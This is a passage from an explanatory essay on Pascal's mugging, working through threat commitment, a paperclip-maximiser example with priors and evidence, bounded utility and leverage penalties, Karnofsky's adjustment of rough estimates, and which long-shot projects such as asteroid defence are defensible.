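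In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson rejects Elga's principle. He argues that such principles usually confuse uncertainty, where an agent has no basis for precise probabilities, with risk, where it does. He also argues that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, the agent may have no precise probability of being a copy, and the mugger can't rely on the agent to calculate one.

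A selfless agent doesn't mind torture in either case, so the mugger has to threaten something outside the simulation. He might also simulate a paperclip maximiser to find out whether threatening the real one would work. Suppose he runs one copy and, if it gives in, demands resources worth 1,000 clips from the original. If the copy refuses, he gives up. Neither agent can tell whether it is the copy, so both make the same choice. The original loses 1,000 clips if their policy is to give in and nothing if it is to refuse, so the possibility of being a copy counts in favour of refusing.

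The mugger might instead say that he is simulating people the agent cares about. If he created them only as hostages, he would have had no reason to create them had he predicted that the agent would refuse. An agent that starts refusing after they exist can't prevent their creation, although it may discourage the next mugger.

A torn sky is also weaker evidence of the mugger's power if the agent is in a simulation. A simulator could produce it with little effort, and it proves only that someone controls what the agent sees. Someone who controls one small simulation may have no power over 3^^^^3 lives. The agent should therefore be more willing to believe that it is in a simulation than to believe the simulator's claims about the world outside.

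### What commitment requires

To deter a threat, the agent must commit to a policy before the mugger decides whether to threaten it. If the agent waits until he arrives, the number of threats is already settled, and it will compare only the cost of paying with the risk of refusing. A mugger may try to commit himself first, by arranging to carry out his threat if the agent refuses, whatever its policy is. The agent's policy has to cover that case too, or every mugger will claim to have committed himself.

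An agent with unbounded utility might commit itself to paying even if it fixes its policy early, because it evaluates policies with the same probabilities and utilities that it uses for single payments. Mowshowitz answers that he gave little weight to genuine Matrix Lords when he chose his policy, and much more to people who might be mad or lying. His probability of a genuine offer jumps when a stranger makes the claim, but he keeps to the policy until he sees the sky tear open. He admits that this is inconsistent and defends it as reasonable for someone with limited computing power. An ideal Bayesian agent can't use this defence, because it would already have allowed for the jump when it chose the policy.

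Muggers must also be able to predict the policy. They might learn it from the agent's past behaviour or, for an AI, by reading its code. A policy of refusing won't deter muggers who don't know about it or don't believe it. Some won't try to find out, because trying the same story on everyone they meet takes no effort. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that even announcing a willingness to pay would attract many muggers, because few people would both want to exploit him for five dollars and be able to reach him for less than that. Mowshowitz thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that somebody would try the mugging on him for fun within a year.

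## The numbers and derivations to demand before paying

Suppose a stranger tries the mugging on an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. He asks for a tonne of steel, enough for a million one-gram clips, and threatens to destroy 10³⁰ clips in a distant galaxy if the AI refuses. The AI places no value on its own survival, and its utility has no upper limit. It should hand over the steel if D × V > c, but the stranger has told it only how many clips are at stake. The table lists what else it needs to know, with answers invented for illustration.

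| What the AI should ask for | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| The cost, including the best other use of the steel | 10⁶ clips |
| The stake, in the AI's own utility | 10³⁰ clips |
| A prior for the stranger's story, with its derivation | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The likelihood ratio of the evidence he has shown | 1 |
| The difference paying would make if the story is true | 1, the most favourable to him |
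| The same sums for rival hypotheses | One rival, with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰¹ |
| A proof that the AI's expected utilities converge | None |
| The effect of a policy of paying | 500 more strangers ask for steel |

### The cost and the stake

If the AI hands over the steel, it gives up whatever the steel's best alternative use would have produced. If it would otherwise bend the steel into clips, it loses a million clips. If the steel could mend a warehouse roof and save five million clips from rust, it loses five million. The best alternative might be another long shot. A probe with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding ore for 10²⁰ clips is worth 10¹¹ clips in expectation, so a mugger's offer would have to be worth more than that. In this example, the best alternative is making clips.

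The stake depends on what the AI values. If it counts every clip that ever exists, it loses nothing when someone destroys an existing one. If it counts only the clips that survive to some distant date, it should ask where the 10³⁰ clips are, since they would weigh about half as much as Jupiter. If the stranger meant clips that the AI hopes to make one day, and it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making them, the stake would fall to 10²⁷. But he says the clips already exist, so the AI's doubts about them belong in its prior rather than in the stake.

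With a cost of 10⁶ and a stake of 10³⁰, the break-even probability is 10⁻²⁴.

### The prior and the evidence

A derivation of the prior would list each part of the story and how many bits it takes. The AI might allow 40 bits for the distant clips, 40 for a weapon that could destroy them, and 20 for a reason anyone with such a weapon would want a tonne of steel. Listing the parts lets the AI check them separately. If its telescopes had already found the clips, the first 40 bits would disappear and the prior would rise to 2⁻⁶⁰. The threat would then put an expected 870 billion clips at risk, and the AI should hand over the steel.

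The stranger might ask whether the AI could make 10³⁰ statements with this much confidence and be wrong only about once. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't do this for a much larger number, but says this is no reason to raise the probability of any story he hears. If he did that for every story, the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

The AI also shouldn't do what Bostrom's Pascal did and name a probability before hearing the threat. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* argues that the probability must depend on the details of the offer, and that nobody can sensibly assign one to whatever a mugger might say next. As part of this argument, it wrongly claims that if infinitely many possible promises each have a positive probability, those probabilities must add up to either 1 or infinity. They can add up to one in a quadrillion. The advice is still good, because a mugger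 who knows the probability in advance can choose a stake large enough to outweigh it.

A liar would say the same words as a genuine mugger, so the stranger's speech has a likelihood ratio of about 1. To reach the break-even probability, he would need evidence with a ratio of about 1.3 million, or 20 bits. He could provide it by vaporising an asteroid of the AI's choice, provided that no more than one liar in 1.3 million could fake that.

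### The verdict

The expected saving from paying is

2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10³⁰ ≈ 0.8 clips.

The mugger demands a million clips, so the AI refuses. It would refuse even if it were certain that a genuine mugger would keep his word.

The rival hypothesis in the table is that the stranger needs the steel to finish his weapon, so giving it to him would lead to the clips' destruction. With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰¹, this hypothesis reduces the expected saving by 0.4 clips. A policy of paying also increases the loss. If 500 more strangers hear that the AI pays, and it pays them too, it loses 501 million clips instead of one million.

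These sums cover only two hypotheses, while the AI's prior contains infinitely many, some with far larger stakes. De Blanc's proof probably extends to an AI that counts clips without limit and uses a complexity prior, in which case its expected utilities don't converge. According to a LessWrong reference page, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, his paper does not show that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent, so the AI might find a prior for which it can prove convergence. Until it does, its refusal to pay holds only because it has left out the hypotheses with larger stakes.

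*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes giving gambles infinite expected values of different sizes, so that their expected values don't need to converge. A St Petersburg ticket is worth log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, and a 50% chance of a ticket is worth half as much. An agent could then rank gambles that standard theory treats as equally infinite, but it would be no harder to mug. If an eternity in heaven is worth some multiple of ω, any fixed chance of heaven, however small, is worth more than the ticket.

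### Raising the stake to 3^^^3

The stranger now says he will instead destroy 3^^^3 clips in another universe. Suppose this adds 50 bits to his story, which lowers the prior to 2⁻¹⁵⁰. He has shown no new evidence, but the expected saving is now 3^^^3 / 2¹⁵⁰ clips, and 3^^^3 is so large that the division barely changes its size. The AI therefore hands over the steel, and would hand over its factory too if he asked.

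If the rival story also involves 3^^^3 clips and is still one bit longer, it only halves the expected saving. If it were one bit shorter, the AI would refuse just as firmly.

Each of the usual defences restores the refusal. The table shows which inputs it changes:

| Defence | Input it changes | Expected gain from paying | What would make the AI pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility limit | The stake and the cost | At most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, at a cost of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | About 129 bits of evidence |
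| Leverage penalty | The prior | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ clips, at a cost of a million | About 170 bits of evidence |
| Cutoff at one in a trillion | The prior, which it treats as zero | None | About 110 bits of evidence |
| Policy of refusing | The difference paying makes | Negative | Evidence that refusing won't deter him |

The row for the utility limit sets the AI's utility to n / (n + a trillion), where n is the number of paperclips, and assumes that the AI has a trillion clips of its own. Even if the stranger destroyed every other clip, the AI's utility would fall only from about 1 to 0.5. The leverage penalty divides the prior by 3^^^3, and it counts objects rather than observers so that it covers paperclips.

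Once the stranger's evidence takes the probability above the cutoff, the full 3^^^3 clips count, and the AI gives him whatever he asks for.

The policy row assumes that one genuine mugger in a hundred destroys the clips even after payment, and that a reputation for refusing deters all but one in a thousand. Refusing then keeps the clips safer than paying does, whatever the stake. But the policy doesn't make the AI's expected utilities converge, so the AI also needs one of the other defences.

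### Why rough estimates need adjusting

Nobody could count the bits in the stranger's original story exactly. If the AI has counted 20 bits too many, the expected saving is about 830,000 clips instead of 0.8, which is almost enough to justify paying. The AI therefore has to decide how far to trust its count.

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised people who rank charities by multiplying together rough guesses. Such a person might let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The method doesn't reward better evidence, so charities have no reason to provide any.

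Karnofsky's remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, giving the estimate less weight the rougher it is. The website BeerAdvocate does something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

The same idea works with normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Suppose the AI knows from experience that the values of its projects average zero, measured against its usual use of steel, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new project is worth X, and the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of s. The AI should expect the project to be worth

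X / (1 + s²).

If the estimate is 10 and the error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. With an error of 10, it is only about 0.1. Karnofsky supposes that a mugger's claim is so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself, which makes the adjusted value X / (1 + X²):

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | Adjusted value if the error is as large as the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
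| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |

In the right-hand column, the mugger does worse by claiming more. Karnofsky adds that assuming such a claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong isn't enough, since a large enough claim would still outweigh that discount. A mugger can improve his position with independent evidence, but not by repeating the same story. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 1, so the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 5.

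Adjusting estimates matters more when an agent picks the best of many options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than predicted, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the agent compares ten projects that are all worth zero, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. The projects with the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to come top by mistake.

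The AI should adjust other people's probability estimates and its own rough guesses, but not a probability it has calculated from its own prior by Bayes's theorem, because adjusting that would count the prior twice. It might also need to adjust its estimate of the stake. At the end of Russell's dialogue, Arnauld asks Pascal how confident he is about his utilities.

### How the shape of the prior matters

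In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that donors should adjust their estimates, but said that normal and log-normal distributions (the latter is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) were both the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging.

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on this choice. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives values above 40 a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁰. An AI with this prior has almost ruled out the mugger's claim before he speaks, and would also dismiss a real discovery that made steel 40 times more useful than its usual projects. Ord pointed out that even ordinary health programmes don't fit a log-normal curve, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

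The width of the curve also matters. Another reader, David Barry, considered an estimate that a charity saves a life for $100, which would put it in the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

The mugger can win if the prior has a different shape. Suppose the chance that a tonne of steel could save X clips is 1/X². A claim of 10³⁰ clips is then worth 10⁻³⁰ clips. If the chance is 1/√X, the same claim is worth 10¹⁵ clips, and a larger claim would be worth more. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* makes the general point that a mugger gains by promising more if the prior falls more slowly than the promise grows. A complexity prior falls too slowly to offset some enormous promises.

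The same notes recommend a prior that falls exactly as fast as the promise grows. If it fell faster, they argue, an agent that refused to give a mugger $20 could still lose it through 2,000 requests for a penny. But the recommended prior has the same problem. Suppose averting any threat, whatever its size, is worth half a clip to the AI. It won't give up a tonne of steel at once, but it will give up a tenth of a gram, and the stranger can ask for that ten million times to get the tonne. The AI should therefore treat a series of demands from the same stranger as one deal.

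### Testing Balfour's mugger

The mugger in the pub in Balfour's dialogue is harder to dismiss than a man with magic powers, because he gives Pascal's descendant real academic work on humanity's future, which the descendant checks online. The figure of ten quadrillion future lives assumes that the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time. The mugger says the tenth of a life that Pascal expects to save with a £2 pint is worth 200 days, but it is worth 2,000 by his own figure of 20,000 days per life.

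If £2,000 would save a life elsewhere, the price of the pint would save a thousandth of a life, or 20 days. On these figures, Pascal is right to buy it. How well supported are the figures when checked against the AI's list of questions?

The research supports only the stake, and Pascal makes a mistake even there. He thinks humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are up, so he divides the stake by 100. This would be right if extinction always came almost at once. If the risk is the same in every century, the expected number of future lives is about 21% of the maximum, and the pint saves about two lives. At a risk of 1% per century, however, humanity can expect only about 100 more centuries, and the pint saves a ten-thousandth of a life, or two days, so Pascal should keep his £2. The break-even risk is about 0.1% per century.

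In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) makes this argument about efforts to prevent extinction in general. He argues that, across a range of assumptions, a high risk of extinction makes prevention much less valuable, because averting one catastrophe achieves little if another is likely to follow. People often take a high risk as a reason to spend more on prevention.

Pascal does not derive any of his probabilities. He gives the brewery story one chance in a million, but it has at least four parts: the brewery makes vaccines, no other laboratory is close to a vaccine for this plague, the electricity supplier will cut the brewery off over £2, and nobody who works there will find the £2. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance given the ones before it, the story has a probability of 10⁻¹², a million times lower than Pascal's figure. At that probability, and with his own estimate of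 the stake, the pint is worth about three minutes of life.

He could also look for evidence, since a phone call to the brewery might settle whether it makes vaccines. Bostrom's Pascal had no such way to investigate the Seventh Dimension.

After Pascal pays, the mugger warns him that the future of humanity will mug him every day. For example, if he drives to a shop near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop uses calming blue packaging, which might stop some future leader from making a rash decision, and suggests treating the two risks as equal. The mugger objects that two stories can both be possible without being equally likely, and that even the smallest difference would decide the matter.

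The mugger is right that the risks needn't be exactly equal, but Pascal has to choose using his estimate of the difference. If the other shop is ten minutes further away, avoiding the envoy is worth the drive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Pascal can't estimate such a small difference from stories. He could have invented one for either shop, so thinking of one is hardly evidence about which is safer. If his prior for the difference is centred on zero, his adjusted estimate stays very close to zero, and he can choose the nearer shop. Hiller and Hasan reach a similar conclusion by pairing off remote possibilities. Using an adjusted estimate doesn't require the pairs to match exactly, but the estimate must be extremely close to zero, which again depends on the prior.

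### Defensible long shots

Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term "Pascal's mugging". In *Pascal's Muggle*, he complains that people apply it to any high-stakes charity, whether or not its chance of success is small. A small chance of success is not enough to make a project a mugging.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of asteroids large enough to devastate the planet. It puts the chance of an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and suggests most people are glad that astronomers look for them. Suppose a survey and a deflection system could remove this risk for a century. With eight billion people alive, that would save between 800 and 8,000 lives in expectation. If $2,000 would save a life elsewhere, the project is worth between $1.6 million and $16 million, counting only people alive today. Anyone who wants to spend more has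 to count future generations and defend an estimate of how many there will be.

A sceptic can check the source of every number in this calculation. The prior comes from the record of past impacts, and engineers have tested ways of deflecting an asteroid. Searching for asteroids can also weaken the case for spending more, because the estimated risk falls when astronomers find that no large asteroid is heading for Earth. Unlike a mugger's promised payoff, the threat can't be inflated to outweigh a donor's doubts, and paying for telescopes doesn't encourage more threats.

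A wager without a mugger can still fail these tests. Wilkinson's donor, who could fund research into blissful minds made of exotic matter, has nobody to distrust. But if the researchers can't explain why the chance of success is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰, the donor can't tell whether the chance of creating 10¹⁵⁰ happy lives justifies the cost.
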